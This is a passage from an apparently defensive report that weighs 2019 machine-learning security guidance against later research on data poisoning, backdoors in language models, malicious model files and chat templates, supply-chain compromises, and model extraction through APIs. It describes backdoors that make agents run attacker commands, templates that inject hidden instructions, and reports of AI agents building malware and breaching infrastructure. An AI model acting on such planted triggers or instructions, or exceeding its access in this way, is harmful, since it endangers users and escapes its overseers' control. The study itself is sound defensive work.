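where *N* is the number of messages and *p* the share that mention a clinic or hospital. An attacker who plants 250 messages in one day raises the count by two and a half standard deviations. One who plants 50 raises it by half of one, which happens by chance all the time.

| The alarm goes off at | False alarms | Chance of catching 250 planted messages | Chance of catching 50 |
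|---|---|---|---|
| 200 above normal | About eight days a year | 69% | 7% |
| 300 above normal | About one day every two years | 31% | 0.6% |

Real mail varies more than this, because hospitals send reminders in batches and spammers send the same message to thousands of people. The alarm is therefore weaker than the table suggests.

Adding up the daily counts helps detect a patient attacker. Someone who plants 50 messages every day has planted 1,800 after 36 days, while the standard deviation of the total has grown only to about 600, so the total is three standard deviations too high. However, the attacker may need far fewer than 1,800 messages, and few companies' mail stays steady for 36 days.

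Narrower counts work far better. If one clinic's name normally appears in 20 reported messages a day, the standard deviation is about 4.5, so 50 extra messages would be easy to notice. The provider doesn't know which clinic to watch, but it could count thousands of names and set the threshold high enough to avoid most false alarms. Someone would still have to check spikes with harmless causes, such as a clinic sending out flu vaccine reminders. This is tedious but possible, and it is probably the most useful form of the guidance's daily check. It fails if the attacker targets something the provider isn't counting.

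### Removing records that look odd

The guidance describes poisoning as an attack that "injects outlying training samples" and advises teams to remove them. A year earlier, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) had shown in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that an attacker who expects outlier removal can get around it. They trained simple spam filters on a public collection of email from the company Enron, using five common ways of removing outliers. Adding 3% planted data raised the filters' error rate from 3% to 24%.

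One of the five detectors discards any message that is too far from its five nearest neighbours in the data. The attacker gets past it by planting messages in clusters. Six copies of the same strange message each have five neighbours at distance zero, so none looks isolated.

Another detector discards messages that are too far from the average of their class. A few planted messages barely move that average, so clustering them doesn't help the attacker. Instead, the attacker works out which messages would do the most damage while staying just inside the limit. Each planted message can then look normal by itself, and only their combined effect is harmful.

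Koh and colleagues gave their attacker many advantages, including knowledge of the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. They also didn't have people check the planted messages, some of which might have looked absurd to a human reader. The older attacks they tried, which ignored the defenses, all failed. Removing outliers is therefore useful against careless attackers, such as those who send a filter an entire dictionary, but a clean result from the detector is weak evidence that a careful attacker hasn't poisoned the data.

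Marshall and colleagues also suggest choosing learning methods that tolerate some bad data. Jagielski and colleagues built one, called TRIM, in the same work that produced the warfarin figures. TRIM fits a model to all the records, keeps the ones the model predicts best, fits a new model to those, and repeats until the model stops changing. In most of their experiments, TRIM kept the error within 1% of what it would have been without poisoning.

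They also proved a limit on the damage. Let *α* be the number of planted records divided by the number of clean ones. For ordinary linear regression, if TRIM finds the best possible solution, there is a group containing at least a share 1 − *α* of the clean records for which

$$\text{error with poisoning} \le \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right) \times \text{error without poisoning}$$

At the 8% poisoning rate, *α* is about 0.087, so the error on at least 91% of the clean records can be at most about 10% higher than the clean model's error. This bound is strong against indiscriminate poisoning, but it doesn't limit the error on the other 9%, and a targeted attack may be aimed at only one patient.

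*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) repeats the warfarin test with only 2% planted data and a related defense called iTrim. iTrim significantly reduced the number of patients who would have received an unacceptable dose.

TRIM keeps as many records as there were clean ones originally, so someone has to estimate that number, which a real team can seldom do. *TraceGuard* (2026), which covers data that pairs images with text, describes a defender who doesn't know whether there is any poison, how much there is, or what the attacker is targeting. Removing too few records leaves some poison in, while removing too many discards unusual but clean records, which in a medical dataset may belong to the patients who most need an accurate dose.

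### Training with and without a record

The third defense in the guidance is reject-on-negative-impact, or RONI. The team trains one model with a new record and one without it, then compares their accuracy on test data it trusts. If the record noticeably lowers accuracy, the team rejects it. The method is appealing because it measures harm directly, whatever the record looks like.

Testing each record with its own training run is also slow. If a million new records arrive each day and each run takes one minute, checking one day's data would take almost two years of computing. A team could instead test all of one account's reports together, which takes less computing and makes a coordinated attack easier to see.

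The main difficulty, more than speed, is that a targeted attack may barely change the model's overall accuracy. Suppose the test set has 10,000 messages and one of them is an appointment letter from the clinic under attack. If the model learns to hide every letter from that clinic, its accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. The spam filter's team put several appointment letters in its hand-labelled test set, so it might catch this attack, but only because somebody had already thought of it.

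RONI also tests records one at a time, while poisoning usually takes many records together. If it takes a few hundred to change the model's behaviour, adding any one of them changes almost nothing, so they all pass the test. In linear regression experiments, Jagielski and colleagues found that the error was up to 71 times higher with RONI than with TRIM.

### A few hundred documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker has to poison a fixed share of a dataset, which would make large datasets safer, as it was reasonable to hope in 2019. The experiment was the largest of its kind up to then. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers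 a model learns), and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data.

Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

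They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, which is closer to what the spam filter's team does every night. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

This is bad news for anyone who relies on counting. If an attacker plants *k* records, the count rises by

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{Np(1-p)}}$$

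standard deviations. In the mail provider's case, 250 planted messages raised it by 2.5. If the provider had 100 times as many messages and the attacker still needed only 250, the figure would be 0.25. So the larger the dataset, the better the poison hides in it.

Souly and colleagues noted that producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and that they hadn't tested whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

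Two groups tested further training and got results that seem to conflict. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that praised one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that would make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer.

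| | Souly and colleagues | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million to 13 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 600 million to 4 billion |
| What the planted text taught | Writing gibberish after a trigger | Preferring one brand, with no trigger | Running a command after a trigger |
| Smallest amount that had an effect | 250 documents | 0.001% of the training text, the least they tried | 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% |
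| After further clean training | Weakened slowly in one test | Mostly faded, especially in larger models | Survived, especially in larger models |

In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, the smallest dose of planted text raised the preference for the attacker's brand from about 53% to 64%. After clean fine-tuning, the model differed from an unpoisoned one by only about two points. Hu and colleagues planted far more text in their main experiment, 0.1% of the total. With an ordinary-looking trigger that might appear in a user's own request, their largest model ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts for 93% of the test requests, even after three stages of clean training. The figure was about 10% with a rare string hidden in the request, and 1.4% in a single training run with the smallest dose.

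The trigger may be one reason for the disagreement. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations may correct a general bias that affects many answers, but a backdoor stays inactive during those conversations, so the training doesn't correct it. The amounts of planted text and the behaviours also differed, and all of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but haven't shown it.

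Testing the finished model is unlikely to show whether its training data was poisoned. On standard tests, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in the agent experiment scored 58.5% on average and the clean one scored 58.3%. The team could look for the trigger, but would have to guess what it was.

Nor does a small amount of poison do much to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, used larger doses than the backdoor experiments and measured how much worse the poisoned models became at predicting clean text. If *ε* is the poisoned share of the data, the relative loss of quality roughly followed

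$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

where *C* and *a* depended on the size of the model and how long it had trained. They proved that, under standard smoothness assumptions, *a* should be 2. The values they measured weren't whole numbers, and most of their paper is about why.

For a team trying to detect poisoning, the exact exponent matters less than the general shape of the relationship between poison and damage. Suppose 1% poison makes a model 4% worse. Then 0.01% poison makes it 0.0004% worse if *a* is 2, or 0.04% worse if *a* is 1. Either effect would probably be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between training runs.

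### Getting poison into a public dataset

All of these experiments start with the poison already in the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could put it there.

The first uses expired web domains. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and everyone who uses the dataset downloads the images afresh. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. In a simulation, they needed only 1,000 images with suitable captions to make a model misidentify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

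To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some of the expired domains and recorded requests for images without serving any. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. New datasets are exposed too. On the day its makers released the COYO-700M dataset, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that someone could have bought for less than $1,000 in all. Some domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to collect the data.

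The second way uses Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but models are trained on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, which copy the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can make a false edit shortly before an article is copied, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the site an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without editing anything, that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. They acknowledged that limits on editing and bans would probably keep a real attacker well below that.

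Graf and colleagues studied a third way, leaving comments on ordinary websites. They followed a planted comment through each step from web page to finished dataset.

| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page accepts comments | 3.4% of pages |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page survives the filters for language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | About 0.13% |

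That share is small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the dataset they studied. To get 250 poisoned pages into the finished data, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages, which automated software could do. The filters removed most pages, passing 5.5% of those with planted comments and 7.2% of those with the original comments, a difference that wasn't significant. Graf and colleagues simulated the attack on copies of real pages, so they didn't test whether websites would have blocked the comments. Companies with private filters may also get different results.

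There is much less evidence of real attacks. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison two of the datasets. They found one suspicious domain, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. Most known cases resemble Tay, which Siva Kumar and colleagues list as a real example of poisoning, or the false reports sent to Gmail. In both, attackers corrupted a system that learned from its users, and the results were obvious. In the case of Marshall's oil customer, nobody knows whether the attacker meant to poison a model.

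This is not very reassuring. People notice when a chatbot turns racist, but a successful targeted attack on a large dataset would leave few traces, and hardly anyone has a reliable way to look for them.

### What a record of origin can prove

A team that can't recognise poisoned data by looking at it can still track where the data came from. Marshall and colleagues called this tracking essential to trusting the data.

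The simplest tool is a hash. A dataset's maker computes a hash for every image and publishes it with the list of web addresses. Anyone who downloads an image computes the hash again and discards the image if the two differ. This blocks the attack that uses expired domains, as long as the maker computed the hashes before the attacker took over the domains. After Carlini and colleagues told the makers about the problem, the makers of six of the datasets began publishing hashes.

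This protection can discard a lot of usable data, because a hash changes even when a website only resizes a picture. Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset that originally had 3.3 million images. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A team that insisted on a match would discard more than 60% of the surviving images, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Some hashes ignore small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

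A more basic limitation is that a hash can prove that data hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the data was accurate then. If the oil website computes a hash of its figures every evening, and an attacker changes the figures in the afternoon, the hash will match the altered figures. A digital signature shows who published a snapshot and that nobody has altered it since, but it has the same weakness, because the website would sign figures the attacker had already changed.

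Signed snapshots are still useful after a break-in. If the website discovers the break-in a month later, its customers can compare the snapshot from the day it happened with the one before it and see which figures changed. Without the snapshots, they would know only that some of their data was bad.

Delaying a dataset's release can also catch some poisoning that hashes can't. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. By their figures, volunteers undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. The delay would therefore remove most false edits, but not those plausible enough that nobody questions them. A general crawl of the web has no trusted earlier version to compare it with and no editors to correct it.

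Marshall and colleagues also ask whether the team documents its data in the style of *Datasheets for Datasets*. That paper proposes that every dataset come with a written account of its purpose and how its makers collected it. The spam filter's team would learn from a good datasheet that strangers can contribute to a dataset, which is the first thing the team needs to know. But a datasheet can't list poison that the makers didn't notice. Graf and colleagues would like the record to also separate a page's main text from its comments, because current filters judge the whole page at once. A developer could then drop the comments or check them more strictly.

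For its own reports, the spam filter's team decides to record the date, the account that filed each report and every nightly model that trained on it. That would be enough to trace a group of false accounts, but not the attack on the clinic. In that attack, honest users correctly report the attacker's spam, so the record leads back to them instead of the attacker. The team therefore also has to record who sent each reported message, even though spammers change their addresses constantly.

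### Recovering from poisoning

Suppose that in June the clinic complains that its patients have stopped seeing their appointment letters. The team searches its records and finds that, starting on 3 May, users reported several hundred spam messages that used the clinic's wording. It sets these suspicious messages aside, goes back to the model from 2 May, and retrains it on all the other data since then. The team tests the new model on real letters from the clinic before releasing it.

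This might take a day or two, and it depends on records and old models that the team would not have kept before going through the questions in the 2019 guidance. If the team could restore the old model but not pick out the bad messages, it would lose a month of learning about new kinds of spam. If it had kept models for only a month, the last clean one might already be gone.

Recovery is a different matter for a company that trains a large language model from scratch. As Graf and colleagues point out, it may have to start again. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed to train a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens (pieces of text) at about 6*ND* operations. Souly and colleagues trained on about 20 tokens for each parameter, which gives

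$$6N \times 20N = 120N^2$$

A model ten times as large therefore costs about a hundred times as much to retrain. Suppose a rented chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Retraining a model with 13 billion parameters would cost about $28,000, and one with a trillion parameters about $170 million. These figures leave out staff, failed runs and the months of delay.

Few companies would spend $170 million on a suspicion, and the evidence would rarely amount to more than that. A cheaper option is to go back to a version saved partway through training, but planted documents are usually scattered through the whole dataset, so most saved versions will have been trained on some of them. The company could also keep training on clean data and hope the backdoor fades. Souly and colleagues saw this happen slowly in one experiment, but the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted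 survived three stages of clean training. The company would have no good way to check whether the clean training had worked unless it already knew the trigger.

Retraining also doesn't undo the effects of decisions people have already made with the poisoned model, such as the patients' missed appointments and the oil company's lost bets.

Hu and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee clean data, so it is more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them. They suggest running the agent in isolation, giving it few permissions and asking a person to confirm risky commands. The spam filter already has a modest defense of this kind, because the model's classification alone can't hide mail from a sender the user has written to before. Some of the clinic's patients would therefore have kept getting their letters even if nobody had discovered the attack.

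## Can a team verify the models and libraries it depends on?

The spam filter's team can record where its own training reports come from, but it has no such record for the language model it started with. The team also runs libraries written by strangers. Marshall and colleagues tell teams to list all such dependencies and ask them, "Why are you using them and how do you verify their trustworthiness?"

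The 2019 guidance treats three kinds of dependency as separate threats.

| Dependency | What goes wrong | Advice in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| A model from a public collection | An attacker sabotages a model that many others build on | Use as few outside models and datasets as possible, include them in the threat model, and protect connections with logins, access controls and encryption |
| A model that an outside company trains for the team | The company tampers with the training data and delivers a backdoored model | Train sensitive models in-house, catalogue the training data, and threat model the dealings with the company |
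| Ordinary software libraries | An attacker exploits a flaw in the software around the model | Follow the SDL's usual practices |

### Following the advice when someone else made the model

In 2019, Marshall and colleagues wrote that teams were already reusing large companies' models because training one from scratch took so much data and computing. Their example was ResNet, an image recognition model from Microsoft that other teams adapted to their own tasks.

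The spam filter's team could still follow the advice by dropping the language model and training a small classifier on its own mail, which would be cheap but probably worse at recognising reworded spam. The makers of the email assistant don't have that choice, since few companies can afford to train a very large language model from scratch. They can only fine-tune an existing model in-house. That keeps their own data private, but as Hu and colleagues showed with their backdoor, it may not undo what happened during the original training.

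Any team can still use logins and encryption. These make it harder for an outsider to swap the model during download, but they don't help if the maker's own copy is bad.

An outside company that trains a model controls both the training process and the resulting model. Marshall and colleagues warn that by the time a customer discovers a backdoor, the harm has already happened, and the customer can't trust the model or any training data the company supplied. A customer could ask for the code and data and repeat the training, but would then pay for training twice. Two honest runs also seldom produce identical weights, so a mismatch would be weak evidence of tampering.

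Many companies now fine-tune a model through its maker's API and never receive the model file, so they can test the model's answers but can't inspect its weights. The most useful advice that still applies to them is to threat model their dealings with the maker, including what data they send and what actions they let the model's answers trigger.

### How a model file can run code

For years, PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, saved them by default in a format called pickle. Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects, and it can carry an attack like this:

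1. When a program saves a model, Python writes a series of instructions for rebuilding it.
2. Some objects need a function to rebuild them, so an instruction can name almost any function on the computer and call it.
3. An attacker adds an instruction that calls a function for running operating system commands.
4. An engineer loads the file. Python follows the instructions in order, and the attacker's command runs with the engineer's permissions.

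The attack succeeds when the model file is loaded, before anyone queries the model. Since January 2025, PyTorch has by default loaded only a short list of approved object types, but older versions and some other programs don't have this protection.

Attackers have evaded the scanners that search pickle files for dangerous instructions. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models, that connected the victim's computer to an attacker's. The files were broken just after the malicious instructions. The site's scanner failed on the broken part and did not flag the files, but Python would run the malicious instructions before reaching that part.

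The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, removes the instructions altogether. A safetensors file begins with a list of the name, shape and position of each block of numbers in the model, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader only has to copy the numbers into memory. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects a file if the listed blocks don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't add a program at the end.

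However, a model usually comes in a folder with other files, and safetensors protects only the weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake version of a Llama model that appeared on Hugging Face on 24 November 2026. Its configuration file pointed to Python code that stole passwords and keys. The code ran before the computer read any weights, but only if the user had turned on an option to trust the publisher's code.

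An AI agent had built the fake model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's machine and published its keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The site disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and the researchers who found them saw no sign of a real victim.

### Instructions hidden in a chat template

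Two days later, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two uploaders. The models used GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file includes a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. The template can add instructions the user never sees.

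One uploader had hidden a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of two model files, in a part that the software that loads GGUF files doesn't read. Days later, the uploader changed the templates so that the models began every answer with a command. Copying and running that command would have unpacked and started the hidden program. When a trigger phrase appeared, the other uploader's templates gave an instruction to download and run a script, aimed at any agent that could run commands.

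People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times, some perhaps more than once. Hugging Face had blocked the models by 29 November, according to *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026). A scan finds only the methods it can recognise, so the true proportion of malicious models may be higher than five in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000.

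Switching to safetensors would have blocked the hidden program but not the hidden instructions, because safetensors models also have chat templates, in a separate file. Hidden instructions are fairly easy to deal with because a template is readable text. The spam filter's team can review it once, keep its own copy, and compare any later version with it.

### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor in a model's weights is much harder to find than malicious code. A scanner can look for the suspicious function calls that malicious code has to make, such as one that opens a connection. A backdoored model contains the same kind of numbers as a clean one and does the same arithmetic. The backdoor isn't in any single number, and nobody can tell from billions of numbers how the model will respond to every message.

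Suppose someone has trained the team's downloaded model to treat any message containing three particular words as legitimate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of possible triggers, counting word order, is

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$$

Trying every possible trigger would take about 4,000 years at a thousand tests a second, and ordinary accuracy tests don't help. Researchers have built detectors that search more efficiently, but a clean result rules out only the kinds of trigger the detector was designed to find.

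The team can limit the damage a backdoor could do. It already scans attachments for malware separately, and it could ensure that this scan always runs, regardless of the model's output. A backdoored model could then let advertising through, but not a known virus.

### Incidents the guidance's questions might have prevented

Most of the documented damage came through ordinary libraries. The case that best fits the guidance's questions happened in December 2022 and involved PyTorch's experimental "nightly" version, which needed a package called torchtriton. PyTorch kept this package on its own server, and nobody had registered the name on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public collection from which most Python programmers install libraries.

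Someone then uploaded a package to PyPI with the same name as one that PyTorch's nightly version depended on. Python's installer preferred PyPI's copy, so people who used it to install the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the uploader's package. When a program loaded it, the package sent out details of the computer, up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and the keys used to log in to other machines. PyTorch reported that users of its stable version were unaffected. According to the security company Wiz (2022), the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

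If PyTorch's engineers had asked how they verified each dependency, they would have had to work out where the installer got torchtriton. They would probably have noticed that anyone could claim the name on PyPI. After an attacker claimed it, they renamed the package and registered a placeholder.

The same question would have protected users from the fake Llama model, since they had no good reason to trust a new account with no history. It might also have discouraged people from using the models with poisoned templates. But the guidance doesn't mention that a downloaded model can come with a program that rewrites the conversation, so a team wouldn't have known to check for one.

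### Malicious releases from trusted projects

The question is much less useful when a trusted project publishes the malware. In December 2024, attackers got into the build process of Ultralytics, an image recognition library with almost 60 million downloads. According to Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*, they used a flaw that someone had already reported. The library then installed cryptocurrency-mining software on users' computers. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) lists four malicious releases, which were available for more than 12 hours.

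The malicious Ultralytics releases came from the official page of a popular, well-maintained project, so a user could have cited all of these facts as reasons to trust them.

LiteLLM, an open-source tool that gives programs access to many companies' language models through one interface, had the same problem twice in 2026. The March attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software and its dependencies for security flaws. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy's compromise on 19 March, through several other projects, to LiteLLM on 24 March. The attackers used a publishing token exposed through Trivy to release versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys.

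LiteLLM then strengthened its release process, but attackers got through again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account. In May, someone had accidentally published a master key to an internal tool. Staff noticed, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to steal a token that gave full control of the company's code.

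A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. With the owner's token, the attacker could have removed the original rule anyway.

The malware ran every time Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. About 49,000 downloads followed, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could run. As of late October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in.

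Marshall and colleagues ask whether a team can revoke a partner's access promptly, and LiteLLM's staff could have asked the same about their own keys. But they already knew the key had to be revoked. They needed someone to check that it had been, which is the purpose of the last of the Threat Modeling Manifesto's four questions.

### Fixed versions and a waiting period

Users had a simple defense against these releases, which was not to install them immediately. Many programs fetch the newest version of a library at every installation. People install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and the malicious March versions were available for 152 minutes. With 119,000 downloads in that time, the share of installations that received malware was about

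$$\frac{119{,}000}{1{,}700 \times 152} \approx 46\%$$

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) concludes that 40 to 50% of installations weren't tied to a particular version. A team can fix its versions with a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every library. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the March attack didn't affect people who ran LiteLLM from its official Docker image, because that image, which packages the program with its libraries, used fixed versions.

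A team has to update its libraries eventually, and PyPI recommends setting the installer to ignore releases less than about three days old.

| Malicious package | How long it was available | Would a three-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About five days | Only for the first three days |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | More than 12 hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
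| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 1 hour 45 minutes on PyPI | Yes |

Waiting works only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime. It also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises teams to use a tool that can exempt urgent fixes from the wait. Even so, this setting would have prevented more of the documented damage than asking any question in the 2019 guidance.

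### What a signature proves

Model signing puts a digital signature on a whole model. The publisher hashes every file in the model's folder, including any chat template, and signs the list of hashes.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model signing tool in April 2025. NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue that year, but most models on Hugging Face still had no signature for a user to check.

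Signatures are valuable when attackers break into a site that hosts models. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026) found no evidence of tampering with public models. With signatures from the original publishers, users could have checked this for themselves.

But, as with signed data, a publisher can unknowingly sign files that an attacker has already changed. LiteLLM acknowledged that in October its own release process "built, signed and published" the malicious version. It has since replaced its stored signing key with temporary credentials, so attackers can no longer steal the key. That change wouldn't have stopped the October attacker, who controlled the release process.

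The Ultralytics case shows the value and the limits of such records. The project's releases normally came with attestations, signed statements of which process had published them. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the first malicious releases had valid attestations, because the attacker had tampered with the build before the normal process published it. The later releases had none, because the attacker had uploaded them with an old token that nobody had revoked. An installer that required attestations would have rejected the later releases but accepted the first. Investigators also learned from the attestations where to look.

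A valid signature shows that a team has the same model as everyone else and identifies someone to hold responsible for it, but the model may still contain a backdoor.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product and their versions. An AI bill of materials also lists the models and datasets, and can describe how the maker trained each model. The product's developer usually writes the list and may give it to customers. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, added entries for AI in 2023 and 2024, respectively.

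A list of dependencies is most useful when a package is compromised. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including one from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM could tell its users that they were safe because its software contacts Mistral's service directly and never loads the package. A company with hundreds of products would need an up-to-date list for each one to answer as quickly.

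Marshall and colleagues tell teams to identify all outside dependencies, and a team that kept the results would have much the same list. For the spam filter, it would include the language model, the public dataset and every library, with the exact version of each.

A bill of materials, like a datasheet, can only include what its author knows. Many leading model makers don't publish their training data, so even in a standard format, the most important entry for detecting poisoning is often blank or vague.

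### Whether the software is still easier to attack

The incidents since 2019 mostly support Marshall and colleagues' claim that the software a model depends on is easier to attack than the model itself. The attackers stole keys, claimed an unused name or exploited a known flaw, and none of them needed to understand machine learning. Even those who poisoned models' templates did not change the weights.

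Ordinary bugs are common in this software too. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues examined 854 machine learning code repositories in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025). Denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows were the most frequent problems. Some of the most severe came from general-purpose components, such as OpenSSL, which encrypts connections, and Pillow, which reads images. Marshall and colleagues had anticipated this with the example of a customer who uploads training data made to exploit a bug in a common library.

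The same study compiled 93 threats to machine learning, 55 of them from academic papers. Researchers therefore study attacks on the learning layer a good deal, whether or not criminals use them.

The record of incidents is itself biased toward malicious software, because people notice it. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM in March, the first 79 minutes after the upload. A backdoor in a model's weights might never lead to a report. Money probably matters too, since a thief can use a stolen cloud account the same day, while a backdoor in a stranger's spam filter is harder to sell.

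Which layer is easier to attack also depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants to take over the spam filter's server would do better to steal a library maintainer's password than to poison the model. The attack on the clinic's letters targets the learning layer directly and requires only an email account.

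## Can controls on queries protect a deployed model?

An attacker who queries the spam filter through its API needs neither a stolen password nor access to the training data. Marshall and colleagues put a boundary between the caller and the model, defended by authentication, rate limits, strict input formats and less detailed answers. Authentication does little against a paying customer, who passes it. How well the other controls work depends heavily on what the customer wants and how large the model is.

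### Copying a small model

Suppose a filter looks at only two features of a message, the share of words in capitals ($x_1$) and the share that are links ($x_2$). It is a logistic regression, the same kind of model as the filter that adds up word weights:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 1$$

Here *p* is the probability of spam, and the left side is called the log-odds. A customer who knows the equation's form but not its three numbers can work them out with three queries.

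| Query ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Probability | Log-odds | Rounded probability | Log-odds after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1.00 | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.50 | 0.4 | −0.41 |

The first query gives the bias, −1. Subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and 0.5.

If the API rounds its answers to one decimal place, the same method gives weights of about 1.69 and 0.44 and a bias of −0.85. These are 12 to 15% too small, which looks like useful protection. But a spammer mainly wants to know which messages will pass, and that depends on where the log-odds cross zero. For the original model, the crossing is at

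$$2x_1 + 0.5x_2 = 1$$

and for the copy, after scaling, it is at

$$2x_1 + 0.52x_2 = 1$$

If messages were spread evenly over all values of the two features, the models would disagree on about 0.5% of them. Rounding shrank all three numbers by a similar amount, and most of the error cancelled out.

A customer can still get close to the exact numbers. They look for the value of $x_1$ at which the rounded answer changes from 0.4 to 0.5, where the true probability must be 0.45. Finding that point to within a thousandth takes about ten queries, since each query halves the range. Finding three well-chosen points takes about 30 queries and gives all three numbers to within about 1%. Rounding makes the attack take ten times as many queries, but 30 queries cost almost nothing.

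Models on real services were not much harder to copy. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied a logistic regression model on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, for about seven cents. The copy matched the original on every input they tested. They had trained the target models themselves, so the attacks harmed no one.

The 2019 guidance advises teams to return less detail with predictions, citing a paper by Tramèr and colleagues. But in that paper, rounding confidence scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on the equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, though they still worked far better than attacks that used only labels.

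Copying a model was also possible from labels alone, but it took more queries. For two-class models, about 830 queries on average produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs. Models with more classes took 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 at most. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, 65,000 queries would have cost $6.50. The spam filter's team was right to consider returning "spam", "unsure" or "legitimate" instead of a score, but for a simple model this only increases the number of queries needed to copy it.

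### Input formats and rate limits

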